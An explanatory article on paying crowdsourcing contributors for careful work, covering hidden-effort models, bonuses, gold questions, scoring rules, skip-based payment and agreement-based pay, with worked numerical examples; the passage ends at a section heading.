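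The method looks for large groups of raters who agree. The reliable raters form one such group, containing a fraction $\alpha$ of the crowd, and there can be at most $1/\alpha$ separate groups of that size. If a fifth of the raters are reliable, there are at most five groups to consider, and the manager can compare each group's ratings with a few of the manager's own.

Finding the groups is hard because each rater scores only a few items, and two raters almost never score the same ones. The algorithm treats the ratings as a large table with most entries missing. It estimates each rater's list of top items, requiring the lists to have a simple overall structure. It also limits how many items each list can contain, so that a spammer can't gain influence by giving half the items the highest score. Then it ranks the lists by how well they fit the manager's ratings, averages the best ones and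 rounds the result to a final selection.

The main theorem states that, with at least 99 per cent probability, the average quality of the chosen items is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average. If $\beta$ is the fraction of items the manager wants, each rater has to score on the order of $1/(\beta\alpha^3\varepsilon^4)$ items, and the manager has to rate on the order of $\log(1/\alpha\beta\varepsilon)/(\beta\varepsilon^2)$. Neither amount depends on the number of raters.

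The workloads can still be enormous. The theorem leaves out constant factors, but if these are set to one, with a fifth of the raters reliable, a tenth of the items wanted and $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, the manager rates about 6,200 items and each rater rates 12.5 million. According to the paper, the figure for raters is probably higher than necessary, while the manager's is close to the minimum. Each rater's workload is inversely proportional to the cube of the reliable fraction, so it grows eightfold each time that fraction halves.

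The reliable raters don't have to agree with the manager exactly, as long as they also rate one item higher than another when the manager thinks it is substantially better. On good-or-bad judgments, raters who match the manager's view three times out of five would qualify. Their errors must be independent, so the theorem doesn't cover mistakes they have in common. The theorem also treats $\alpha$ as fixed, but among paid raters it depends on whether careful work is worth the effort to them.

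## Why a self-interested contributor lowers effort

Paid contributors can decide how carefully to work. Economists and computer scientists analyse that choice with a simple model in which effort improves the data but is a burden to the contributor, and the platform can't see how much effort the contributor makes.

### Effort, cost and accuracy

More effort reduces the spread of a contributor's errors in numerical readings. In Jin and colleagues' model for *Theseus*, each worker picks a standard deviation between a personal best and a personal worst, and a smaller one takes more effort. *Optimum Statistical Estimation with Strategic Data Sources* (Cai, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, 2018) also assumes that effort has diminishing returns. For example, a contributor's readings might have a standard deviation of 8 with no effort and 4 after one minute of care, but getting to 2 might take another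 two minutes. In both models the errors average zero at every level of effort, so lower effort makes the readings less precise without biasing them.

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, model yes/no tasks in which each contributor chooses between no effort, which gives an accuracy of 0.5, and full effort, which gives that person's maximum accuracy. The maximum differs between people, and the platform need not know it. Each person's maximum must be at least 0.5, which a platform can ensure by testing people before they start. Contributors choose their effort separately for each task, whereas in the *Theseus* model they work equally hard on all of them.

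Suppose that careful work on a yes/no task takes extra time and attention that a contributor values at 4 cents, and raises the chance of a right answer from 0.5 to 0.9. The platform receives only a "yes" or a "no". A careful contributor is still wrong one time in ten and a guesser is right half the time, so the platform can infer little about effort from a single answer, even if it later learns the truth. It usually doesn't learn the truth, and Dasgupta and Ghosh point out that checking every answer would be as much work as doing all the tasks.

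### Flat pay

Flat pay is a fixed payment $w$ that doesn't depend on the quality of the data. If effort $e$ costs $c(e)$, the contributor's utility is

$$u = w - c(e)$$

The payment is the same for every $e$, so the contributor does best by minimizing cost. The other contributors' choices don't appear in the formula, so the least effort is a dominant strategy. If careful work costs 4 cents and the task pays 10, the contributor keeps 6 cents by working carefully and 10 by guessing. If the platform doubles the pay, they keep 16 or 20. Careful work is worthwhile only if it earns at least 4 cents more, on average, than guessing, and under flat pay it earns no more, however high the pay.

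The level of flat pay affects who takes part. At 3 cents a task, a guesser gains 3 cents and someone who insists on working carefully loses 1 cent, so low pay drives away careful people first.

Careful work also takes time that could earn money elsewhere. Yin, Chen and Sun (2013), in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, argue that a worker on a fixed rate is better off handing in the minimum acceptable work and starting the next task. At 10 cents a task, a worker who spends a minute on each earns $6 an hour, while one who guesses every ten seconds earns $36, as long as there are enough tasks.

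Jin and colleagues give the example of measuring air quality with a phone. Leaving the phone in a pocket is less trouble than holding it in the hand, and the phone still sends a reading. Under flat pay, both readings earn the same amount. The *Theseus* model treats pocket readings as merely noisier, but real ones might also have a shared error.

### One careless person in a hundred

Contributors might still take care if they wanted an accurate result for themselves, for example because they use the air-quality map. Suppose 100 people each take one independent reading with a standard deviation of 2, so that the average has a standard deviation of 0.2. If one person slackens and their standard deviation rises to 8, the figure for the average becomes

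$$\sqrt{\frac{99 \times 2^2 + 8^2}{100^2}} \approx 0.214$$

One careless person saves effort, and the map is almost as good as before. If all 100 people are careless, the standard deviation of the average rises from 0.2 to 0.8.

Economists call this a free-rider problem. Each person who lowers their effort adds $(8^2 - 2^2)/100^2$, or 0.006, to the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the average, regardless of how many others do the same. Suppose each unit of variance costs every user of the map 100 cents in bad decisions, and a careful reading costs 4 cents of effort. Lowering effort then saves a person 4 cents and costs them 0.6 cents, so it is a dominant strategy even for people who use the map. If all 100 people do it, each saves 4 cents but loses 60 cents through worse decisions.

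Truth discovery makes a single careless person matter even less. If the algorithm weights readings by their precision, the careless reading gets a sixteenth of the weight of any other, and the standard deviation of the average is 0.201 instead of 0.214 with equal weights. Under flat pay, the careless person loses influence on the result but no money. If everyone's standard deviation is 8, all the weights are equal and the standard deviation of the average is 0.8 again.

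The 4-cent task follows the same pattern. The majority of five careful contributors is right 99.1 per cent of the time. This drops to 97.2 per cent if one of them guesses and to 50 per cent if all five do. At a flat rate of 10 cents each, the platform still pays 50 cents in total.

### Weights learned from past work

The Dawid-Skene model treats accuracy as a property of the contributor. Yin and colleagues note that crowdsourcing research often assumes that each worker has an inherent error rate. In the hidden-effort model, accuracy also depends on the payment rule, so the same person may be right 90 per cent of the time under one rule and 50 per cent under another.

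An experiment on Mechanical Turk showed that a person's reliability can change within minutes. Each worker did two tasks of the same kind in a row. In one version, they looked for five differences between two pictures, for 1 cent plus a bonus if they found all five. When the bonus dropped from 32 cents on the first task to 4 cents on the second, the number of differences found fell by 0.76 more, and the time spent by almost a minute more, than among workers whose bonus stayed at 32 cents.

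A weight learned under one payment rule can therefore be wrong under the next. Suppose one contributor has been right 90 per cent of the time and two others 70 per cent. Their Dawid-Skene weights are 2.20, 0.85 and 0.85, so the 90 per cent contributor outvotes the other two together. If a bonus ends and this contributor starts guessing, the weighted vote is right only 50 per cent of the time, while an unweighted vote would be right 70 per cent.

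Dasgupta and Ghosh credit a similar worry to David Evans of Udacity, an online education company. Students who want to grade their classmates' homework must first grade some screening assignments well. They have less reason to be careful afterwards, so their screening results may overstate how well they grade later.

Recomputing the weights from the latest data helps if only a few contributors have slackened, because they stand out from the rest. But a payment rule applies to everyone, so when a platform cuts a bonus, all its contributors have the same reason to slacken on the same day. Websites seldom have such a shared reason to become less reliable. Because self-interested workers may all reduce their effort, Jin and colleagues reject the usual assumption that most sources are fairly reliable.

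A contributor's accuracy can also vary within one batch of work. A contributor who is careful on half the tasks and guesses on the rest has an average accuracy of 0.7. A single weight based on that average is too low for the careful answers and too high for the guesses.

### Noise, default answers, copying and sabotage

Saving effort is one of several reasons for bad data, and how much harm the data do depends on how the contributor produced them.

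| Behaviour | Motive | Cost to the contributor | Effect on the combined answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy work | To save effort | Low | Errors largely cancel if they are independent |
| Default answers | To save effort | Almost none | Answers all lean the same way |
| Copying | To be paid without doing the task | Low, if others' answers are easy to find | One person's errors count many times |
| Sabotage | To gain from a wrong result | Up to the full cost of careful work | The result moves in a direction the saboteur chooses |

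Dasgupta and Ghosh describe workers who are asked to check images for objectionable content but could instead declare every image clean. Suppose 10 per cent of the images are objectionable, and 40 of 100 workers check carefully, with an accuracy of 0.9. If the other 60 guess at random, about 66 workers are right on any given image, and the majority is almost never wrong. If the other 60 always answer "clean", at most 40 workers can vote against an objectionable image, so the majority always passes it.

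The majority vote is then still right on 90 per cent of the images, so the failure is easy to miss. The one-coin Dawid-Skene model, starting from that vote, makes the problem worse by estimating that the 60 default answerers are always right and the careful workers are right only 82 per cent of the time.

Copying can make the average much less accurate even if the copied reading is good. In the air-quality example, suppose 50 of the 100 people copy one careful person's reading instead of taking their own. Fifty-one readings then have the same error, and the standard deviation of the average rises from 0.2 to 1.03, which is higher than the 0.8 when all 100 people are careless but independent. Contributors who give their tasks to the same language model can cause a similar problem. In *Data-Driven Pricing for Sensing Effort Elicitation in Mobile Crowd Sensing Systems*, the journal version of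 the *Theseus* paper, Jin, He and colleagues (2019) distinguish their problem of reduced effort from research on copiers and on people who take part under several identities.

A saboteur may have no interest in saving effort. Cai and colleagues contrast their model with research on data providers who already have the correct answers and distort them to steer the result in their favour. If ten of the 100 people add 20 to their readings, the average shifts by 2, which is ten times its usual standard deviation. On the 4-cent task, a saboteur has to work out the answer before they can reliably reverse it, so they may put in the full 4 cents' worth of effort. A payment rule that offers a few cents more for careful work can persuade a lazy contributor, but it is unlikely to sway someone who stands to gain $50 from a false result.

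### Experiments on pay and quality

The hidden-effort model predicts that higher flat pay brings in more work but not better work, and that pay tied to quality brings in better work. Mason and Watts (2009) tested the effect of higher pay in two experiments. Yin and colleagues report that workers received a fixed reward per task and could choose to do more tasks. With higher rewards, they did more tasks, but the quality didn't improve. Afterward, workers at every pay level said a fair price would have been higher than what they got, and better-paid workers named higher prices. This suggests that workers used the pay on offer as an anchor, or reference point, for what the work was worth, so the better paid didn't feel generously treated.

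Watts described the tasks in a lecture that The Penn Gazette reported. The researchers took traffic-camera pictures shot two seconds apart, shuffled them and paid people to put them back in order, which is hard when the traffic is slow. People who were paid more stayed longer but were no more accurate. The magazine calls the extra money a bonus for accuracy, but Yin and colleagues describe a fixed reward.

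Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, tested whether pay tied to quality improves the work. They paid 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers 50 cents each to proofread an article of 500 to 700 words with 20 inserted typos. Some workers got no bonus, some got an extra $1 unconditionally, and some got an extra $1 if they found at least 75 per cent of the typos that other workers found.

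Flat pay on Mechanical Turk still depends partly on quality, because a requester can reject poor work, which leaves the worker unpaid and lowers their approval rating. Ho and colleagues therefore guaranteed half of the workers their base pay if they found a single typo, and there was always one before the third line. The table gives the average number of typos found, relative to workers with ordinary base pay and no bonus.

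| | No bonus | $1 for everyone | $1 for good work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary base pay | 0 | +1.3 | +1.3 |
| Guaranteed base pay | −1.5 | about 0 | not significantly different from ordinary base pay |

Guaranteeing the pay lowered quality, as the model predicts. The threat of rejection may also explain why the unconditional dollar improved quality among workers on ordinary pay, since they had more to lose if the requester rejected their work. But workers with guaranteed pay also found about 1.5 more typos when everyone got the extra dollar, which the simple model can't explain unless they doubted the guarantee.

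With the conditional bonus, the average cost per worker was 97 cents, compared with $1.50 when everyone got the extra dollar. In a second task, 800 workers judged whether pairs of images were identical. Those who could earn $1 for getting 80 per cent of the pairs right did better than those who got it unconditionally.

The size of the bonus also mattered. Ho and colleagues ran another proofreading experiment, in which they offered 451 workers 5 cents, 50 cents or $1 for finding 75 per cent of the typos. The 5-cent bonus made little or no difference, and workers found on average 1.4 more typos for each extra dollar offered. Yin and colleagues had found no difference in quality between bonuses of 4, 8, 16 and 32 cents when the bonus stayed the same for both tasks. Ho and colleagues point out that all four bonuses were large compared with the base pay of 1 cent, and that Yin's experiment had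 no group without a bonus. Even the smallest bonus may already have led workers to make most of the effort they were willing to make.

Workers' beliefs about a bonus rule can matter as much as the rule itself. In an article with 20 typos, a bonus threshold of "25 per cent of the typos found by other workers" is about the same as one of "5 typos". Workers who were given the percentage found 1.9 more typos on average, perhaps because they didn't know how many there were. A threshold of 100 per cent did no better than no bonus, and some workers may have given up on reaching it.

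*Crowd IQ* (Kosinski, Bachrach and colleagues, 2012) found that Mechanical Turk workers' performance on a standard IQ questionnaire didn't simply rise with pay.

A bonus can improve quality only if more effort produces better work. In the proofreading task, each extra minute was associated with 0.42 more typos found. Time and quality had no such link in handwriting recognition or audio transcription, and bonuses made no significant difference overall in those tasks. The 400 workers who transcribed short clips of heavily accented speech presumably couldn't hear the words any better by trying harder, since those without a bonus got only 75.4 per cent of the words right. In the hidden-effort model, this means that accuracy with effort was hardly above accuracy without it. Ho and colleagues recommend that requesters first run a small trial at a fixed rate and check whether the people who take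 longer do better.

### Contributors who take care without a bonus

Many contributors do more than the minimum required. On the handwriting task, workers without a bonus got 95.2 per cent of the words right, which left little room for a bonus to improve accuracy. In the proofreading experiments, workers who needed only five typos for their bonus read as far into the article as those with the 25 per cent target, although someone who cared only about money would have stopped after finding the fifth.

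Ho and colleagues allow for this in their own model, in which a worker chooses the quality $q$ that maximises

$$U(q) = p\,\Pr(\text{base} \mid q) + b\,\Pr(\text{bonus} \mid q) - c(q)$$

Here $p$ is the base pay, $b$ is the bonus, and the probabilities are the worker's own beliefs about getting each. If the base pay is certain and there is no bonus, only the cost $c(q)$ depends on quality, as under flat pay. But the cost can be negative for a worker who enjoys the task, who may then do careful work for a flat rate or for nothing.

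Horvitz, Schwamb and colleagues compared volunteers on science projects with paid workers on a difficult real-world task and found that requesters can use payment to trade quality for speed.

Paying for quality can also weaken the motives people already have. In an experiment summarised by Ho and colleagues, Gneezy and Rustichini gave college students fifty IQ-test questions. A large enough bonus for right answers improved their performance, but a very small one made it worse than no bonus. Leal (2025), in *Hiring Intrinsically Motivated Agents*, cites an experiment by Falk and Kosfeld in which employers could impose a minimum effort on their workers. When employers did so, total effort fell towards the minimum.

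On the 4-cent task, some contributors would feel bad enough about guessing to work carefully for flat pay. If the platform adds a bonus that pays only 1 cent more on average for careful work than for guessing, these contributors might become less careful, and those who only want to save effort would still be 3 cents better off guessing.

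## Paying against answers that can be checked

Flat pay gives contributors no reason to take care. A platform that can check some of their answers can give them one by paying for correct answers. For example, an employee could redo one answer in ten without telling contributors which answers will be checked.

### The smallest bonus

Suppose the platform checks a random share $q$ of the answers and pays a bonus $B$ for each checked answer that is right. Effort costs $c$ and raises the chance of a right answer from $p_0$ to $p_1$. A careful contributor expects $qBp_1 - c$ per task and a careless one expects $qBp_0$. Care is worthwhile if the difference in expected bonus covers the cost, so the smallest bonus that works is

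$$B = \frac{c}{q\,(p_1 - p_0)}$$

On the 4-cent task, effort raises accuracy from 0.5 to 0.9. With one answer in ten checked, the bonus is 4 / (0.1 × 0.4), or 100 cents. A careful contributor then earns an average of 0.1 × 0.9 × 100, or 9 cents a task, which leaves 5 cents after the cost of effort. A guesser also earns 5 cents, because half of all guesses are right, so the platform has to offer slightly more than 100 cents. Careful work is then a dominant strategy, because nobody's bonus depends on other contributors' answers.

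The average payment to a careful contributor is $cp_1/(p_1 - p_0)$, which doesn't depend on $q$. If the platform checks one answer in a hundred, the bonus rises to $10 and the average payment stays at 9 cents. But the platform spends less on checking. If an expert charges $2 per check, checking one answer in ten adds 20 cents to the cost of each answer, and checking one in a hundred adds 2 cents.

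Rare checks make earnings unpredictable. If one answer in ten is checked, a careful contributor gets no bonus on 91 per cent of tasks. Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, argue that this matters little on crowdsourcing platforms, because workers do tens or hundreds of small tasks a day, so their hourly earnings soon approach the average. That argument is weaker for a $10 bonus that is paid about once in 111 tasks.

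A limit on the bonus also sets a minimum number of checks. If the platform won't pay more than 50 cents for one answer, it has to check at least 20 per cent of the answers, so the number of checks grows in proportion to the number of answers. *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* (de Alfaro, Faella and colleagues, 2016) reaches a similar result for a supervisor who assesses randomly chosen workers, and concludes that the approach doesn't scale.

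The required bonus also depends on the person's accuracy. Someone who reaches an accuracy of only 0.7 with the same effort needs a bonus of $2. If the platform offers $1, this person guesses. If it offers $2, contributors with an accuracy of 0.9 earn an average of 18 cents for work that costs them 4 cents.

Fines would remove the guesser's 5 cents. If the platform pays 50 cents for a right answer and charges 50 cents for a wrong one, the gap between right and wrong is still $1, but on average a careful contributor now earns 4 cents and a guesser earns nothing. Shah and Zhou point out that crowdsourcing platforms allow payments but not penalties, so a requester usually can't fine contributors.

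### When reviewers see the answer first

Ye (2026), in *Washed Out by the Crowd?*, derives the same bonus for an organisation that can compare an analyst's report with the truth. If it checks every report, the bonus is the cost of effort divided by the gain in accuracy, which is 10 cents on the 4-cent task. If it checks a report only with some probability, the incentive is multiplied by that probability.

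Ye mainly studies an organisation that can't make this comparison because other people revise the report before anyone judges it. In the model, each reviewer sees the previous reviewer's answer and a private clue, and picks the answer more likely to be right. The organisation can pay the analyst if the final answer is right, or if it agrees with the analyst's report.

Let $S$ be the probability that a right first report leads to a right final answer, and $R$ the probability that review corrects a wrong one. Paying for a right final answer multiplies the effect of the analyst's effort by $S - R$. Paying for agreement between the first report and the final answer multiplies it by $S + R - 1$. If both multipliers are positive, paying for agreement gives the stronger incentive when $R$ is above one half. When reviewers usually correct mistakes, the final answer depends little on the analyst's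 effort, but a report that survives review was probably right.

In Ye's numerical example, effort raises the accuracy of the first report from 0.55 to 0.65. If we read the units as dollars, effort costs half a cent, the bonus can't exceed 20 cents, and checking every first report directly would require a bonus of 5 cents.

| Reviewers | Chance that review corrects a wrong report | Bonus for a right final answer | Bonus for agreement |
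|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 8.8 cents | 27.6 cents |
| 2 | 45% | 13.3 cents | 18.5 cents |
| 3 | 53% | 18.5 cents | 15.4 cents |
| 10 | 69% | 75.0 cents | 11.1 cents |

With ten reviewers, the final answer is right 76 per cent of the time after a right first report and 69 per cent of the time after a wrong one. Whether the final answer is right is therefore such a weak sign of the analyst's care that a bonus based on it would have to be far above the limit. The ranking reverses if the first report is so reliable that no reviewer's clue can outweigh it. Reviewers then always copy the report, so paying for agreement achieves nothing, while the final answer is exactly as accurate as the analyst's report.

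Ye's model assumes that reviewers want to be right and get their clues without effort, so it doesn't cover paid reviewers who approve everything without looking. If reviewers did that, agreement would be useless as a measure, and the platform would need a way to check them too. De Alfaro and colleagues propose arranging workers in a hierarchy, which gives them an incentive to make an effort without requiring a supervisor to assess a fixed share of them. The scheme works with workers of limited skill, but only if the crowd contains enough proficient ones.

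### Gold questions

A platform can also prepare its checks in advance by mixing in gold questions, whose answers it already knows. The bonus formula still applies, with $q$ as the share of gold questions. One expert answer can test thousands of contributors, so gold questions are much cheaper than redoing work afterwards. Known answers can also help repair the aggregation, as in the example with the five contributors. However, gold questions give the platform no new data, so if they make up a tenth of the questions, a tenth of the paid work goes to testing.

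*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of gold questions used to measure a worker's quality should be the square root of the number of labels the worker provides. A worker who labels 400 items would get 20 gold questions. Only about 5 per cent of the answers would then be checked, so using these questions to pay for effort on the 4-cent task would take a bonus of $2.

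Workers can also learn to recognise gold questions. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* notes that when the pool of gold questions is small, the same ones come up repeatedly and workers flag them. Suppose a tenth of the questions are gold and workers recognise 80 per cent of those. They can take care on the ones they recognise and guess on the rest. An unrecognised question has only a 2.2 per cent chance of being gold, so the bonus needed to make care worthwhile on it rises from $1 to $4.60.

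Checco, Bates and Demartini, in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, built a system that lets workers identify gold questions together. A browser plug-in sends information to a shared server, which works out which questions are likely to be gold. Randomising the questions or generating gold automatically didn't defeat it. Workers could use the system to cheat by neglecting the other questions. In an experiment on data from a commercial platform, however, workers who used it spent more time on the suspected gold questions without neglecting the others, so overall quality rose.

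Many platforms pay one bonus for passing a test instead of a bonus for each right answer. Suppose contributors get the bonus if they answer at least 75 per cent of the gold questions correctly. A contributor who is careful on every task has an accuracy of 90 per cent, and one who is careful on three quarters of them has an accuracy of 80 per cent. With 20 gold questions, the first passes 99 per cent of the time and the second 80 per cent. With 1,000, both almost always pass, so the longer, more accurate test makes it safer for contributors to be careless on some tasks.

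Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, analyse this problem for companies that pay people to produce training data for language models. If the annotators' effort were fixed, the randomness in who passes would shrink exponentially as the number $n$ of gold questions (those with known answers) grew. But annotators cut their effort until they are close to the pass threshold, where chance matters most. If the company adjusts the threshold to keep effort at its target, the variance of the result shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$. This randomness matters because the model assumes that annotators dislike risk; if they were indifferent to it, one gold question would be enough.

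A common task in this field is to judge which of two chatbot responses is better, and often there is no clearly right answer. Liu and colleagues argue that gold questions should have near-certain answers and look like ordinary questions. They choose gold questions using a model that predicts human preferences. For the tenth of questions on which the model was most confident, its predictions matched the human choice more than 90 per cent of the time on most of six data sets.

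An experiment with 90 annotators compared realistic gold questions with ones that contained an explicit instruction, such as "Please select the first option". Annotators who got all the gold questions right were also more accurate on ordinary questions than those who missed any, and the gap was larger with the realistic gold. This shows that realistic gold is better at identifying careful annotators, but not that a bonus based on it would make anyone more careful. Gold questions with obvious answers may also need only a quick glance, so an annotator could pass them and still guess on the difficult questions.

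For some tasks the platform can't produce gold answers. *Incentives for Truthful Reporting in Crowdsourcing* points out that neither the task owner nor the marketplace may know enough about a task to judge the answers.

### Paying for stated confidence

A platform can learn more from a contributor who says "yes, with 70 per cent confidence" than from one who only says "yes", but it needs a payment rule that makes people report their confidence honestly. If a rule pays in proportion to the probability that the contributor gave to the right answer, someone who is 70 per cent sure of "yes" and reports 70 per cent can expect 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58 per cent of the maximum payment. The same person can expect 70 per cent by claiming to be certain, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

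A *proper scoring rule* removes this temptation. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters maximise their expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. One strictly proper rule pays

$$B\,\big(1 - (x - r)^2\big)$$

where $r$ is the reported probability of "yes" and $x$ is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. For a contributor who believes that the probability is $p$, the expected payment is

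$$B\,\big(1 - p(1-p) - (r - p)^2\big)$$

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when $r = p$. Someone who is 70 per cent sure now gets, on average, 79 per cent of the maximum by reporting honestly and 70 per cent by claiming certainty.

A rule that rewards honesty can still do little to reward effort. On the 4-cent task, someone who makes no effort can honestly report 50 per cent and always get 75 per cent of the maximum. A careful contributor reports 90 or 10 per cent and gets 91 per cent of the maximum on average. If one answer in ten is checked, $B$ must be at least 250 cents for this difference to cover the 4 cents, which raises the average payment from 9 cents to about 23.

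In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li (2020) therefore looks for the proper rule that most increases the payoff from effort while keeping payments within fixed limits. Without the limits, the platform could create any incentive by scaling up the payments. *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (2022) gives the smallest budget for a single task as $2c/p$, where $p$ is the probability that effort reveals the answer. A worker who finds the answer 80 per cent of the time and guesses the rest of the time will be right 90 per cent of the time, which matches the 4-cent task. For that task, the formula gives 10 cents if the platform checks every answer, the same as the simple bonus for a right answer. So the simple bonus already creates the strongest incentive for its size, and asking workers to report their exact confidence costs extra.

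When precision is valuable, the choice of scoring rule also matters because it affects how much evidence an expert gathers. In a chapter of *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), an expert predicts whether a biased coin will land heads tomorrow and can flip it today, at a fixed cost per flip, to learn its bias. Strictly proper rules all make the expert report honestly, but they lead to different numbers of flips. The chapter defines an index that measures the resulting error and finds the rule with the lowest index.

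Under the squared rule, risk-averse people shift their reports towards 50 per cent, because that answer guarantees the same payment either way. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) studies how to design bounded payments for such people when information is costly. A popular alternative, the binarized scoring rule, pays in chances to win a fixed prize instead of in money, which in theory makes attitudes to risk irrelevant.

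In practice it does badly for a different reason, which is that people often misreport even when they know the right answer. In *Belief Elicitation*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2020) asked people to report a probability they had been told. With clear information about the payments, more than 40 per cent of reports were wrong, and only 15 per cent of participants were consistently truthful. In the published version, Danz and colleagues found that explaining the incentives increased the errors, which tended towards the middle of the scale. In an online comparison summarised in *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon found that such rules don't always produce better data than asking people without any incentive.

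### Double or Nothing

Shah and Zhou let contributors skip a question instead of asking them for an exact probability. The platform wants them to answer only if their confidence is above a threshold $T$. The payment depends on $G$ gold questions hidden at random among the others. It starts at a small amount, and each right gold answer multiplies it by $1/T$. Skipping a gold question leaves it unchanged, and a single wrong gold answer reduces it to zero.

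With a threshold $T$ of one half, three gold questions and a maximum of 80 cents, the payment starts at 10 cents and doubles for each right answer. Answering a gold question with confidence $p$ multiplies the expected payment by $p/T$, while skipping multiplies it by 1. Answering therefore raises the expected payment exactly when $p$ is above $T$, whatever happens on the other questions. On yes/no questions the threshold has to be above one half, because a random guess is right half the time.

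The rule seems harsh, but Shah and Zhou prove that no other rule meets two modest requirements. It must make people skip and answer as intended, and it must pay the minimum to anyone whose attempted gold answers are all wrong. At the threshold, a contributor has to be indifferent between answering and skipping, so

$$T\,f(\text{right}) + (1 - T)\,f(\text{wrong}) = f(\text{skip})$$

where $f$ is the payment and the results on the other gold questions stay fixed. Take a minimum of zero and suppose that a contributor gets one gold question wrong and skips the others. The payment must be zero. Now suppose the contributor answers one of the skipped questions. By the equation, a weighted average of the payments for a right and a wrong answer must also be zero. Payments can't be negative, so both are zero. Repeating the argument shows that one wrong answer always leads to zero.

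The rule also pays guessers little. With a maximum of 80 cents and three yes/no gold questions, someone who guesses every answer gets 10 cents on average, compared with 40 cents if the platform paid separately for each right answer. But someone who skips everything also gets 10 cents. Shah and Zhou prove that if the rule paid nothing for skipping everything, unsure people would no longer have a reason to skip.

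Their proof concerns honest skipping and leaves out the cost of effort. Suppose a job has ten yes/no questions like the 4-cent task, three of them gold, and the rule above applies. Careful work costs 40 cents and earns an average of 80 × 0.9³, or 58 cents. That leaves 18 cents, more than the 10 cents a guesser averages, so care is worthwhile. Separate bonuses just large enough to make care worthwhile would pay a careful contributor 90 cents on average, because guessers would also earn more than under this rule. With 20 questions and still three gold, careful work would earn the same 58 cents but cost 80.

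Honest contributors risk earning nothing. Someone who answers every question with an accuracy of 0.9 gets nothing 27 per cent of the time with three gold questions and 65 per cent of the time with ten. If the platform's answer to a gold question were wrong, everyone who got that question right would also get nothing.

Shah and Zhou tested the rule in nine experiments on Mechanical Turk, with 35 workers for each payment method in each experiment. Attempted answers contained far fewer errors under the skipping rule than when workers were paid a fixed amount per right answer, and the total cost was similar or lower. When Shah and Zhou took majority votes among 3 to 11 workers in the five multiple-choice experiments, the skipping rule usually gave fewer wrong results, often half as many or fewer. The experiments changed both the payment and the option to skip, so Shah and Zhou couldn't separate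 the two effects. They call the experiments preliminary because workers can't be expected to fully understand a rule they have seen for only a few minutes.

### Asking contributors whether they made an effort

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Incentivizing Crowdsourced Workers via Truth Detection*, propose a check for tasks with no known answers. After the workers submit their reports, the platform picks some workers at random and asks whether they made an effort. A lie detector, which might use pupil dilation, facial expressions or speech, classifies each reply as truthful or not and is right with probability $d$. A worker who says "no" gets nothing, while one who says "yes" gets a reward $z$ if the detector classifies the reply as truthful and pays a fine $y$ if it doesn't.

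A careful worker who says "yes" expects a payment of $dz - (1 - d)y$. A careless worker who lies expects $(1 - d)z - dy$. Honesty is the better choice for both workers if $d(y + z)$ is at least as large as both $y$ and $z$. If the platform picks a share $a$ of the workers, effort is worthwhile for anyone whose cost is at most $a(dz + dy - y)$.

Suppose the detector is right only 60 per cent of the time and the platform questions one worker in ten. On the 4-cent task, a reward of 120 cents and a fine of 80 cents are enough. Careful workers then earn exactly 4 cents on average, and liars average nothing. Without the fine, the reward would have to be 200 cents, and careful workers would average 12 cents and liars 8.

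Huang and colleagues found in simulations that a detector with 60 per cent accuracy gave the platform 85.4 per cent of the payoff from a perfect one. In *Using Truth Detection to Incentivize Workers in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2022), they add a voting rule that uses the detector's results to combine the answers. With this rule, a better detector can make it worthwhile to motivate fewer workers. The method also resists collusion, since no worker's pay depends on what others report.

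The fines are hard to impose on platforms that allow only payments, and honest workers have to pay them too. In the example with 60 per cent accuracy, a careful worker who tells the truth still loses 80 cents in 40 per cent of the interviews. The 60 per cent figure comes from an earlier experiment on contributions to public goods, and accuracy could be lower among workers who are asked the same question every day and learn to give a convincing "yes".

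The question about effort also doesn't cover the answer itself, so a saboteur who works out the right answer and reports the opposite can truthfully claim to have made an effort and earn as much as an honest worker. Huang and colleagues suggest that the platform could also ask whether workers reported their answers truthfully, but an 80-cent fine is small next to what a saboteur may gain.

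## Paying for agreement with other contributors

Gold questions, spot checks and lie detectors give the platform its own evidence to check a report against. On many tasks, it has only other contributors' answers to the same question. It can still tie pay to quality by comparing those answers, because two people who look carefully at the same picture usually give the same answer.

### Output agreement

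The simplest version, *output agreement*, pays a bonus when a contributor's answer matches that of a *reference contributor*, another person the platform assigns to the same task. In the ESP game, for example, two players label the same image and score if their labels match.

Suppose half of the true answers on the 4-cent task are "yes". Two careful contributors, each right 90 per cent of the time, agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 82 per cent of tasks. A guesser agrees with a careful contributor on 50 per cent. A bonus of 12.5 cents per match is just enough to cover the cost of effort, because the 32-point difference in agreement raises expected pay by 0.32 × 12.5 = 4 cents. Careful work is therefore an equilibrium, and each person keeps an average of 6.25 cents per task after the cost of effort.

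But the bonus that makes care worthwhile also rewards contributors who all answer "yes" to every question without looking. Their answers always match, so each keeps the full 12.5 cents. This is an equilibrium too, because a lone careful contributor would match the others only half the time, earn half the bonus on average, and keep 2.25 cents.

When one answer is much more common than the other, output agreement can fail even if everyone else is careful. In the image-checking job from earlier, 10 per cent of the images are objectionable, and two careful checkers agree 82 per cent of the time. But a careful checker also says "clean" on 82 per cent of images, so someone who always says "clean" matches a careful checker just as often, and no bonus for agreement, however large, makes looking at the images worthwhile.

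### Peer prediction with known probabilities

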